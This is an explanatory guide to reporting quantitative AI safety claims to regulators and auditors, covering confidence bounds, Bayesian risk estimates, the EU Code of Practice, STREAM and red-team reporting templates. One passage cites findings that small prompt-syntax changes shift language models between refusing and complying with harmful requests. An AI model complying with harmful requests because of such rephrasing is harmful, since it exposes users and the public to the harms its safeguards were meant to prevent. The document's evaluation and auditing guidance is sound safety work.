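# How to report quantitative AI safety claims to regulators and auditors: confidence bounds and decision-theoretic risk estimates

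## What a quantitative safety claim says and who reads it

A quantitative safety claim is a numerical statement about how often an AI system fails, or how much harm its failures are likely to do. Developers make these claims mainly to auditors and regulators, who did not run the tests. The same test can support three kinds of claim. A frequentist claim describes how the test would perform if someone repeated it many times. A Bayesian claim gives the developer's judgment, after seeing the results, of how probable it is that the system is unsafe. A decision-theoretic claim also describes the consequences of being wrong.

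Regulators have so far given developers little guidance on which form of claim to use. Levy and Perl argue in *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) that the main AI risk frameworks expect developers to demonstrate safety before deployment, but none defines "acceptable risk" numerically. A developer therefore has to choose the form of its claim as well as calculate the figure.

### The running example

Suppose a developer has built an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools on a user's behalf. The developer runs 3,000 independent trials, each consisting of one session with a simulated user. A trial fails if the agent takes an unsafe action, meaning one that the user did not authorise and cannot undo. No trial fails. The developer expects 10 million sessions a year once the agent is on the market.

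It could send the regulator a confidence statement:

> "In 3,000 independent test sessions we observed no unsafe action. At 95% confidence, the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 sessions."

Or it could send a risk estimate:

> "Based on these tests and what we knew beforehand, we estimate a 0.55% probability that the agent is unsafe and an expected loss of $2.8 million from a year of deployment."

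The risk estimate needs some figures that did not come from the tests. The developer calls the agent unsafe if it fails in 1 session in 1,000, and acceptable if it fails in 1 in a million. Before testing, it gave the agent a 10% chance of being unsafe because about one in ten of its comparable earlier agents had been unsafe. It estimates that an unsafe agent would do $500 million more harm in a year than an acceptable one. These figures are illustrative. Real systems do not fall into only two grades, but using two keeps the arithmetic simple.

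### What the confidence statement means

The failure rate is the probability that a trial ends in the unsafe event, and nobody can observe it directly. An agent that never fails would complete 3,000 sessions without an unsafe event, but so, quite likely, would an agent that fails on average once in 10,000 sessions, a rate that would mean 1,000 unsafe sessions a year.

The source of the test sessions determines which failure rate the developer has estimated. Statisticians call the quantity to be estimated the estimand. According to *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024), defining an estimand means specifying the population of inputs, the handling of the evaluation data and the metric. The same set of runs can be used to estimate several estimands. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) distinguishes an agent's success on the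 tasks in a benchmark from its success after reweighting to a stated population of tasks, and warns against treating a ranking on one as a ranking on the other.

The difference can be large for safety. Levy and Perl cite a finding that minor changes in a prompt's syntax shift leading language models between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 percent. If the developer's simulated users all phrase their requests in one tidy way, the bound of 1 in 1,000 applies only to requests phrased that way. If none of them tries to trick the agent, the bound does not apply to sessions with an attacker, however many trials the developer adds. Levy and Perl acknowledge that their own proposed certification method has this limit, since it measures how a system handles random disturbances of its input, not deliberate attacks.

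A confidence bound is a limit produced by a procedure with a known long-run success rate. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard definition for intervals: in repeated sampling, the procedure has a fixed probability of producing an interval that contains the true value, whatever that value is. The 95% therefore describes the procedure. If a developer computed such a bound for many agents, the true rate would be below the bound at least 95% of the time in the long run.

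It does not follow that this particular agent has a 95% chance of failing less often than 1 in 1,000. Morey and colleagues call that inference the "fundamental confidence fallacy" and show why it fails with a deliberately silly procedure. The procedure takes two measurements and reports an interval containing every number if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. It captures the true value half the time, so it is a valid 50% confidence procedure, yet anyone who looks at the interval knows for certain whether it contains the true value. Jerzy Neyman, who invented confidence intervals, also refused to attach the stated probability to an interval that had already been calculated.

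Some statisticians are less strict. Lee (2026), in *Confidence as Forecast*, points out that someone who must state the probability that a 95% interval contains the true value will, on average, score best by stating 95%. This helps a reader who knows only that a 95% procedure produced the bound, but the forecast ignores what a regulator has learned from seeing ten similar agents. Lee's proof that 95% remains the best forecast after the data are seen applies to a class of unbounded quantities, which excludes failure rates because they cannot fall below zero.

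Even on the generous reading, the developer has not said how likely this agent is to be unsafe given everything known about it, how much harm a failure would cause, or whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is tolerable. At 10 million sessions a year, a failure rate just below that bound would produce close to 10,000 unsafe sessions.

### What the risk estimate means

Getting from a test result to the probability that an agent is unsafe requires a prior, which is a probability distribution for the unknown quantity before the test data come in. The posterior is the distribution afterwards. The statistician Arthur Bowley raised the need for a prior as an objection when Neyman presented his theory, and wondered whether the confidence was a "confidence trick". Drug regulators also work with priors. Big Molecule Watch's *FDA Issues Guidance on Modernizing Statistical Methods for Clinical Trials*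 (2026) quotes a definition by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in which a Bayesian analysis combines study data with a prior that captures "the pre-study information".

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds. An unsafe agent would get through 3,000 sessions cleanly about 5% of the time and an acceptable one 99.7% of the time, so the ratio is about 1 to 20. The developer began with odds of 1 to 9 that its agent was unsafe. The clean run moves them to about 1 to 180, which is the 0.55% in the developer's sentence. A sceptic who began at even odds would end up near 5% after the same test.

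Bayesians can also report a range, called a credible interval, that contains the unknown quantity with a stated posterior probability. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), a confidence interval varies from one dataset to the next around a fixed true value, while a credible interval is fixed for the data in hand and the uncertainty is about the true value. People can therefore read a credible interval the way they would like to read a confidence interval, as a statement of how probable it is that the true value lies inside. However, *Six textbook mistakes in data analysis* (2022) points out that, over many repeated datasets, 95% credible intervals will not in general contain the true value 95% of the time.

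The two ranges sometimes coincide. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* (Stephens, 2023) shows that the usual 95% confidence interval for a normally distributed measurement is also, approximately, a 95% credible interval if the prior is diffuse, that is, nearly flat across the values that the data leave open. Similarly, in the running example, a developer who thought every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely before testing would get a 95% credible bound of almost exactly 1 in 1,000. But hardly anyone holds that view of an agent close to release. Its developer usually expects a failure rate very near zero, and Stephens warns that the diffuse reading becomes doubtful when people have reason to expect such a value.

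Expected loss is the sum of each possible outcome's cost multiplied by its probability. Here the agent has a 0.55% probability of being unsafe, which would add a loss of $500 million, and an acceptable agent adds no loss, so the expected loss is about $2.8 million.

The actual extra loss will be either nothing or $500 million, not that average. The developer also does not say whose losses it counted, which matters because harm to the public may never appear in its accounts. Nor can the reader tell how much of the 0.55% came from testing. A developer that ran no tests and believed from the outset that its agent was 99.45% likely to be acceptable could report the same two figures.

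### Three readers with different jobs

The developer is the first reader of its own safety claim because it has to decide whether to deploy, and it needs probabilities and costs to do so. If holding back an acceptable agent would cost it $5 million, the $2.8 million risk estimate favors deployment.

The auditor has to check whether the claim follows from the records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which is checking whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which is measuring the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. It calls for outsiders to do both, with access to non-public information, because a company that profits from release is under pressure to narrow the scope of its safety work or sign it off early. To verify the confidence statement, an auditor counts the sessions in the logs, checks that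 nobody discarded a failed one, tests whether the sessions were independent and recomputes the bound. The risk estimate needs the same checks and more. An auditor can recompute 0.55% from 10% and ask to see the record of earlier agents behind the 10%, but whether those agents resemble the new one is a matter of judgment that can't be resolved from the logs.

The regulator judges whether the risk is acceptable. Levy and Perl would separate this judgment from the measurement. In their scheme, a public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the domain of inputs to which it applies, which they describe as a normative act. A statistical test then produces an upper bound to compare with that probability. The confidence statement fits this scheme well, but a regulator cannot use a bound such as "below 1 in 1,000" to judge acceptability unless the authority has set a threshold.

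Regulators also have to compare developers, and risk estimates make this difficult. A rival developer that gave its own agent a 1% chance of being unsafe before testing would reach the same 0.55% after only about 600 clean sessions. The two reports would give the same probability, even though one was based on five times as many trials as the other. Confidence statements are easier to compare, but only if the developers tested on comparable sessions and counted the same events as failures.

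These readers will not all want the same document. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) groups auditors with safety engineers, and the regulator's decision-maker with company executives, who may have little technical background and face a yes-or-no choice. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to boards and, in some cases, regulators, and summaries or redacted versions to outsiders.

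### Where the number sits in a safety case

Developers seldom send a number on its own. They often include it in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which the developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and the decision-makers receive it. The paper lists four components of a safety case: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds.

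A number can serve as an objective or as evidence. As an example of an objective, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a probability of 10<sup>-7</sup> a year or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The developer's 3,000 clean sessions are evidence. The argument has to connect the evidence to the objective, and the scope has to include the assumptions, such as that real users will behave like the simulated ones.

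Numbers can also express confidence in a claim, which Barrett and colleagues distinguish from a probability inside the claim because the two are easily confused. If a forecaster predicts a sunny day, and such predictions come true 19 times in 20, the 95% describes the reliability of the forecasting, not the weather. In a safety case, confidence in this sense covers every step of the argument. For a small, seven-component fragment of a case about cyber misuse, Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence in the overall claim required 99.3% confidence in each component. The 95% in the developer's sentence is narrower. It accounts for sampling error in the 3,000 sessions but not for doubt about whether those were the right sessions to run.

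Buhl and colleagues also note the criticism that safety cases can give false assurance, since good ones are hard to write and review. Best practice is to keep the case up to date after release. In the example, it would need updating soon, because at 10 million sessions a year users would get through 3,000 sessions in under three hours.

### Three tests for a reporting form

Readers have to be able to understand the form in which a claim is reported, but they often misread confidence intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, reports misreadings in every population studied, including highly educated people with long experience.

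A quantitative safety claim also has to be checkable. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026), for example, proposes a method for certifying that a model update has not made a system worse. Each audit produces a compact record of the tolerance, the confidence level, the final intervals, the verdict and the point at which testing stopped, and a third party can recompute the verdict from the logs. For a risk estimate, the record would also need to include the prior and the losses.

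Finally, the form of a claim has to lead to good decisions, which even a clear and correct claim may not do. Andrews and Chen (2025) observe in *Certified Decisions* that the connection between confidence sets and the decisions people then make is often unclear. They propose giving each recommended action an upper limit on its loss that holds with a stated probability. In the running example, if harm rises with the failure rate, the developer's bound would become a statement that the extra loss from a year of deployment is below $500 million, at 95% confidence. The risk estimate put the expected loss at $2.8 million. Both figures follow from the same 3,000 sessions and the same assumptions about the cost of failure, but a regulator who saw only the first could easily reach a different decision from one who saw only the second.

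## What rules and standards ask for, and what developers report

None of the rules and standards below specifies whether a developer should send a regulator a confidence statement or a risk estimate. The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced AI models requires developers to estimate how probable and how severe a harm is, but allows them to do so in words. STREAM, a voluntary standard, requires a measure of statistical uncertainty, but only for tests of chemical and biological capability. Developers' published safety reports often omit the counts a reader would need to calculate either a confidence statement or a risk estimate.

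### Risk estimates in numbers or in words

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable models on the market. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, gives these companies one way to meet them. The experts who drafted it assumed that the obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

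A company that signs the Code agrees to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk it identifies. These always include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber attacks; and large-scale manipulation. The company chooses the format of its estimates. It could give a probability distribution, or a percentage range for the probability and a range in euros for the damage. It could also call a risk "moderate", or rate its probability "unlikely" and its impact "high".

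Replacing numbers with words can hide differences that change a deployment decision. The Code covers models and not the systems built on them, but suppose it applied to the agent in the running example. The developer could report a 0.55% probability of a $500 million loss, or it could write "unlikely" and "high". The sceptic who started from even odds and ended close to 5% could reasonably choose the same two words. Yet the sceptic's expected loss is about $24 million, while the developer's is $2.8 million. Holding back an acceptable agent costs $5 million, so deployment is the better choice only under the developer's estimate.

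The confidence statement alone would not meet this requirement, because it gives neither the probability nor the severity of harm. The developer would include it in the report as a test result.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls risk modelling and estimation a major advance over current practice. The article says risk estimation "quantifies" probability and severity, but notes that qualitative formats are allowed. This is an advance in that companies now have to address both, but they can do so without giving any numbers.

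Signatories must then decide whether each risk is acceptable, and they may go ahead with a model only if all of them are. For the four risks above, they must define measurable risk tiers based mainly on model capabilities, though they may add risk estimates. A signatory can therefore clear a model because it falls short of a capability tier, without comparing a probability of harm with a limit.

The Code also requires the company to leave a safety margin, because tests may fail to draw out a model's full abilities, people may get round the safeguards, and similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past. The margin must be "appropriate" for the risk, but the Code does not set its size. A confidence bound can supply part of the margin, since a developer that compares the bound, rather than its best estimate, with its limit has allowed for sampling error. But that may leave little room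 for anything else. If the agent's developer had set its limit at 1 in 1,000, the bound from its 3,000 clean sessions would be only just below it.

In Levy and Perl's scheme, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability. Under the Code, the company sets its own criteria, estimates the risk and chooses the margin, then justifies all of this to the EU's AI Office. The AI Office can question the reasoning, but these provisions don't give it a single number that every company must meet.

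The Code's forecasting rules also allow probabilities but don't require them. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has already reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state their assumptions and uncertainties.

### What has to accompany a test result

A signatory must prepare a Model Report for the AI Office before putting a model on the market. The report must include all the test results relevant to understanding the model's risks. It must explain how the signatory ran and scored the tests, and how it tried to bring out the model's full abilities. The signatory must also state its assumptions about how people will use the model.

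The Code's list of what goes into a Model Report does not include confidence intervals or standard errors. Its glossary mentions sufficiently large samples and measures of statistical significance and power, but only as examples of how a company may show that its tests were rigorous.

Companies must also hand over at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five can show what a session looked like but are too few to check the scoring. If the agent's developer had scored 1% of its sessions incorrectly, a random sample of five would contain no errors 95% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more, and about 300 would give it a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

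In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also released an initial public draft of guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2. In these evaluations, software runs a model through a set of tasks and scores the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, describes three groups of voluntary practices: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. In the announcement, NIST acknowledges that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge and asks commenters which of those in the draft are already established. The comment period ran until 31 March 2026.

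The draft would help with only some safety claims. A developer could run 3,000 simulated sessions as an automated benchmark, but could not run a campaign by human attackers that way. NIST expects to produce further voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is more specific about statistics. In it, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They revised the criteria after feedback from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A reviewer gives a model report one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

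To earn half a point on uncertainty, the report must give a confidence interval for its scores, with the confidence level, or another measure such as a standard error. For the full point, it must also state how many times the developer ran the test. Another criterion covers the number of questions.

The developer also has to choose which summary statistics to report. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative in most cases, because a single dangerous answer can matter more than many harmless ones. In their invented example, a model averages 47.3% but reaches 68.8% in its best run. A confidence interval around the average would not show how high the best run scored.

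A report that follows STREAM also explains how strongly each score counts as evidence. In another invented example, the developer treats a score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting, and a higher score as only minor evidence that it has the skill. Both judgments are likelihood ratios expressed in words. The test is easier than real laboratory work, so a skilled model would be unlikely to score below 60%, while an unskilled one might well score above it. For full credit, the developer must also disclose whether it set these ranges before or after running the test, so readers can tell whether it could have fitted them to the result.

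STREAM is less demanding about overall risk. Developers must state a conclusion about the model's capabilities or level of risk, connect it to the evidence and say what would prove it wrong, but they don't have to give a prior, a probability of harm or a cost. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that a report can meet the standard even if its tests are highly flawed, because they designed the criteria to judge only the reporting.

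Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, proposes a template that would fit both statements in the running example. It has 22 fields and is meant for red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, when those tests produce no harmful output. The developer reports what counts as one trial, the exact numbers of trials and harmful events, and an upper confidence bound. It also reports the likelihood ratio, the prior odds that the system is unsafe, and the loss ratio, which is the cost of deploying an unsafe system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. For the agent, the loss ratio is $500 million divided by $5 million, or 100.

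The table compares what each document requires for the figures in the running example, supposing that all three applied to it.

| Figure | EU Code | STREAM | Kaur's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures in 3,000 sessions | All relevant results and a description of the tests | Number of test items and summary scores | Exact number of trials and of failures |
| Below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence | Not on the list of contents | A confidence interval or other measure of uncertainty | An exact 95% upper bound |
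| 10% prior probability | Not on the list of contents | Not required | Prior odds |
| $500 million loss | An estimate of severity, in numbers or words | Not required | Loss ratio |
| 0.55% probability of being unsafe | An estimate of the probability of harm, in numbers or words | A conclusion about capabilities or risk, in any form | No separate field, but a reader can calculate it |

Developers who report a likelihood ratio also need to state the failure rate they count as "acceptable". In many of Kaur's calculations, an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one, because a 50% reduction is the most common claim in safety reports. The agent developer defines acceptable as 1 failure in a million sessions, so the 3,000 clean sessions cut the odds that the agent is unsafe by a factor of 20. If acceptable meant 1 in 2,000, the same sessions would cut the odds by a factor of only about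 4.5. An auditor who sees only the ratio cannot tell which definition the developer used.

According to Kaur, a laboratory already holds all the data that the template requires, which seems optimistic. Two fields record how often the testing procedure provokes harm from a model known to be unsafe and how often it does so from an acceptable one. These rates determine how much a test result changes the odds that a new model is unsafe. Suppose a red-team campaign provokes harm from 90% of unsafe models. If it also does so from 85% of acceptable ones, a campaign that provokes no harm from a new model cuts the odds that it is unsafe by only a third. If it does so from 10% of acceptable ones, the same result cuts the odds by a factor of nine. Laboratories routinely build reference models with a dangerous capability, so they could measure the rate for unsafe models, but Kaur concedes that the rate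 for acceptable ones is harder to estimate.

### Who sees the details

A regulator may know much more than the public does. Under the European Commission's Code, the AI Office normally gets the full Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The company publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary can leave out sensitive commercial information and describe results only at a high level. So the regulator may have counts even if a public document contains none.

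The company also has to keep a detailed description of its tests and their results for at least ten years after release. If that description includes the counts, the AI Office could recompute a bound years later. For its most capable models, the company generally has to update the report every six months, unless the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed.

STREAM handles secrecy differently because it is a standard for public reports. McCaslin and colleagues accept that some details of a weapons test could help someone misuse a model. STREAM lets the developer withhold such details from the public if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party provides a statement about them. Readers then have to trust that party's judgment instead of checking the details themselves.

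Developers face a similar choice after an outside review. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes four options: publish nothing, state that a review took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report. Publishing nothing carries the least risk of disclosing something harmful, but it creates no public pressure to fix what the reviewers found. Developers may be more willing to accept reviews if they only have to state that one took place, but outsiders then learn nothing about the findings. A summary gives some of the findings and may take less work to prepare and screen than a detailed report.

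For a numerical claim, even a short summary can be enough for a reader to recompute the confidence bound. The agent developer could give its number of sessions, its number of failures and its definition of a failure in two sentences, and this information seems unlikely to help an attacker. Checking the logs would still require an auditor.

Developers have not settled on one of these options. Brundage and colleagues found that public reporting of third-party audits varies by audit, auditor and developer, and they cite analyses suggesting that its quality has declined over time. System cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about the evaluators' methods. Some evaluators, such as METR and Irregular, publish further details themselves.

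### What developers publish

Developers also publish many of their test results in system cards, sometimes called model cards or model reports. Kaur examined nine of these public documents and found only one result reported with exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the nine contained the information needed to judge how much the trials depended on one another.

This is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. Kaur is the paper's only author, calls the review preliminary and is developing the full audit separately. The latest of the nine documents dates from May 2025, so the review cannot show whether reports have improved since. Several of the nine, including those on Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama models, are general technical reports rather than dedicated safety documents. The criterion is also strict. A report that gave a rounded percentage and a sample size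 would presumably fail it, although a reader could often work out the count from those two numbers.

A result can be almost impossible to interpret if the report omits the number of trials. "We observed no harmful outputs" could describe 50 trials or 5,000. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 6% in the first case and 0.06% in the second.

Exact figures can also mislead if the reader mistakes the unit. Kaur takes an example from the model card that Anthropic published for Claude 2 in 2023. On four of 328 prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Treating each prompt as a trial gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of them were harmful. The rate per response is closer to what a claim about deployment needs, because users receive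 individual responses. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to be counted, the four prompts could have produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed and two co-authors (2025) used STREAM to assess fewer reports in more depth. They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these models' documentation was among the most detailed available in spring 2025. Each report included useful details that the other two lacked, but all three had gaps. The weaker areas in every report included examples of test material and detailed lists of elicitation conditions, meaning the ways the developer tried to bring out the model's abilities.

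A low score is hard to interpret when a report omits elicitation details. A model may score badly because it lacks a dangerous skill, or because the testers gave it poor instructions, too little time or no tools. A confidence interval does not distinguish these causes, because a poorly designed test can give the same low score every time.

Developers also alter published benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues point out that when OpenAI tested o3 on ProtocolQA, a benchmark about laboratory protocols, it replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. OpenAI did this to make the test harder and more realistic, which is a good reason. But the altered test has a different estimand under the same name, so an outsider can't compare the result with scores on the original unless the developer documents the change.

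A report can also describe every test it mentions accurately and still mislead by leaving others out. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks developers whether they ran an evaluation on earlier versions of a model without reporting it, and how they deal with the "file-drawer" problem of unpublished tests. In the running example, an unsafe agent has about a 5% chance of a clean run. If the developer ran the whole test five times on such an agent and reported only the best result, the chance of reporting a clean run would be more than one in five, but the published confidence statement would be the same as for a single test. *Evaluation Cards* mentions cryptographic commitments as one safeguard. For example, a developer can publish a hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) of a private test plan and reveal the plan later, so that anyone can check that it has not changed.

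Some of the gaps are understandable. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers write these reports on aggressive commercial schedules, often with contributions from several internal teams and outside evaluators. Developers also have to consider whether publishing the details of a weapons-related test would help someone misuse the model. That concern can justify redacting a question about a pathogen, but it seldom justifies omitting the number of questions in the test.

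A confidence bound also requires little extra work. Kaur calculates that seeing no failures on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, puts the failure rate below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, at 95% confidence. A developer can calculate this in seconds if it knows that it ran 520 independent trials and saw no failures. Kaur argues that for a harm that occurs in about 1 response in 10,000, the developer can claim only this bound from the test, and should publish it instead of reporting that it observed no harmful outputs.

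## Putting a confidence bound on a failure rate

A developer needs only two numbers to calculate a confidence bound: how many trials it ran and how many of them failed. But the bound is valid only if the developer made several choices before the first trial. It should work in this order:

1. Name the unsafe event and the rule for scoring it. In the running example, the event is an action that the user did not authorise and cannot undo. A stricter scoring rule would find more failures in the same sessions.
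2. Fix the trial unit. Here it is one session. If human attackers adapt each attempt to the last one, the unit is the whole campaign. An expert who sends a hundred such probes has run one trial, as Kaur points out, and counting them as a hundred is the likeliest way to overstate the evidence.
3. Fix the population of inputs, which means the simulated users and tasks that could come up, and draw from it at random.
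4. Set the number of trials and the stopping rule. The developer in the example chose 3,000 sessions with no extensions.
5. Run every trial and count the failures, including any that look like flukes.
6. Compute the bound.

### From a count to a bound

Suppose the agent fails with probability p in each session. It gets through one session cleanly with probability 1 − p, and through n independent sessions with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have exactly a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

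p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

For 3,000 sessions the bound is 0.0998%, or about 1 in 1,000. If the agent's true failure rate were higher, it would have had less than a 5% chance of completing them all without a failure, so the developer could rarely have reported a bound this low.

For small failure rates, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. For 3,000 sessions, it gives 0.1%. The approximation is slightly too high for small tests. After 10 trials without a failure, it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

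If some trials fail, the developer can use the Clopper-Pearson method. The upper bound is then the failure rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. Statistical software can compute this bound, which has no simple formula. With one failure in 3,000 sessions, the agent's bound would rise to 0.158%, or about 1 in 630, and with two, to 0.210%, or about 1 in 480. To claim 1 in 1,000 despite one failure, the developer would have needed 4,742 sessions.

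The developer should also state whether the bound is one-sided. The figures above put the whole 5% chance of error on one side, because a regulator mainly wants to know how high the failure rate could be. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% on each side, and after 3,000 clean sessions its upper end is 0.123%, or about 1 in 810. Standard software often defaults to the two-sided interval, so an auditor who recomputes the bound may get a different number even though nobody has made a mistake.

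### The dispute over error bars

Many evaluators use a simpler interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is now the observed rate. This method relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations approximately follows a bell-shaped normal distribution. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it for language models, along with adjustments for related questions.

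Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, agree that evaluations need error bars but argue that the normal approximation fails with fewer than a few hundred data points. They simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3 to 100 questions each, where the model's true accuracy was known. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed data, also fell short. The Wilson interval, a better approximation for proportions, and a Bayesian credible interval with a uniform prior both performed well even in small samples.

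The simulations favoured the Bayesian intervals somewhat, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that those intervals assume. When they tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal approximation and often did better. They accept that the normal approximation works for evaluations with thousands of questions, but object that nobody can easily tell in advance how many questions are enough.

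The approximation needs a reasonable number of failures as well as a large number of trials, and a safe product should hardly ever produce enough of them. After 3,000 sessions without a failure, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, which would mean the developer was certain that its agent never fails. With one, two or three failures, the lower end of the interval would be below zero, which is impossible for a failure rate, and adding more clean sessions would not fix this.

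Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval to Clopper-Pearson, which they consider too wide. That seems right for comparing models, but a regulator relies on a guarantee that the bound will be too low at most 5% of the time. After 3,000 clean sessions, the one-sided Wilson bound is 0.090% and the exact Clopper-Pearson bound is 0.0998%. But an agent with a true failure rate of 0.090% would complete 3,000 clean sessions 6.7% of the time, which is more than the guarantee allows. Clopper-Pearson never exceeds the stated 5%, and here its extra caution raises the developer's reported bound by only about 0.01 percentage points.

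Developers need to label the result, whichever method they use. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* reports that published error bars often have no clear label, so readers cannot tell whether they show a standard error or a confidence interval. The difference is large, since an interval of one standard error either side of the estimate covers the true value only about 68% of the time. The post also reports that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers used any statistical tests.

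### How many trials a claim needs

A developer can also use the zero-failure formula to plan a test. The developer picks the failure rate it wants to rule out, then calculates how many trials without a failure would keep the chance of false certification (an unsafe system passing the test) below 5%. Kaur gives the sample sizes in the middle column below. The last column shows what the running example's 3,000 sessions would achieve at each rate.

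| Failure rate of the unsafe system | Clean trials needed | Chance that it passes 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | almost zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 97% |

Ruling out a failure rate ten times lower requires ten times as many trials. The agent developer ran just enough sessions to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, so its test would be nearly useless for ruling out 1 in 10,000.

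Existing benchmarks can rule out fairly common failures. Kaur examined eight widely used test suites, the largest with 2,100 items, and found that seven had more than the 299 items needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, but none had enough to rule out 1 in 1,000. A model that fails 1 time in 1,000 would pass all 520 AdvBench prompts 59% of the time. Kaur had to assume these failure rates, and two of the suites were not designed to provoke harmful output, so the figures describe the suites' size and not their quality.

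A test that allows no failures may also reject good systems. If the agent's true failure rate were 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the claim requires, it would still have a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 sessions. If the developer planned 4,742 sessions and allowed one failure, the chance of false certification would still be at most 5%, but the chance of rejecting this agent would fall to about 8%. The larger test costs more, and the developer must choose it before seeing any results.

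### Failure rates too low to test

Kaur calculates how rare a failure can be before a clean benchmark result stops being useful evidence of safety. In the main example, a developer can run at most 100,000 trials, an acceptable system fails half as often as an unsafe one, and a result is useful if it at least halves the odds that the system is unsafe. A clean run multiplies those odds by approximately e<sup>−np/2</sup>, where n is the number of trials and p is the unsafe system's failure rate. With 100,000 trials, this factor equals one half when p is about 0.0014%, or 1 in 72,000. If the unsafe system fails less often than that, no benchmark of up to 100,000 trials can provide useful evidence, however varied its prompts are.

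Changing these assumptions moves the boundary. If a clean result had to cut the odds by a factor of 100, the boundary would be at about 1 in 11,000, so fewer kinds of failure could be tested. Kaur derives the required factor from the prior odds and how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If acceptable systems almost never failed, as in the running example, a clean result could halve the odds for failure rates down to about 1 in 144,000. A developer with ten times the budget could test for failures ten times rarer. The budget seems the least certain assumption, because a laboratory could probably run more than 100,000 short prompts but perhaps not 100,000 long agent sessions.

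The result also assumes a fixed scoring rule and roughly independent trials. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the boundary, because failure rates for such dangers are largely unmeasured.

A developer facing such a rare failure can get more from its budget in two ways. It can count a more common event, for example by defining failure to include near misses, but the bound then covers that broader event. Or it can use a test that better separates unsafe systems from acceptable ones. The hypothetical campaign described earlier provokes harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. Kaur calculates that one clean run of it provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from a benchmark on which an unsafe model fails once in 1,000.

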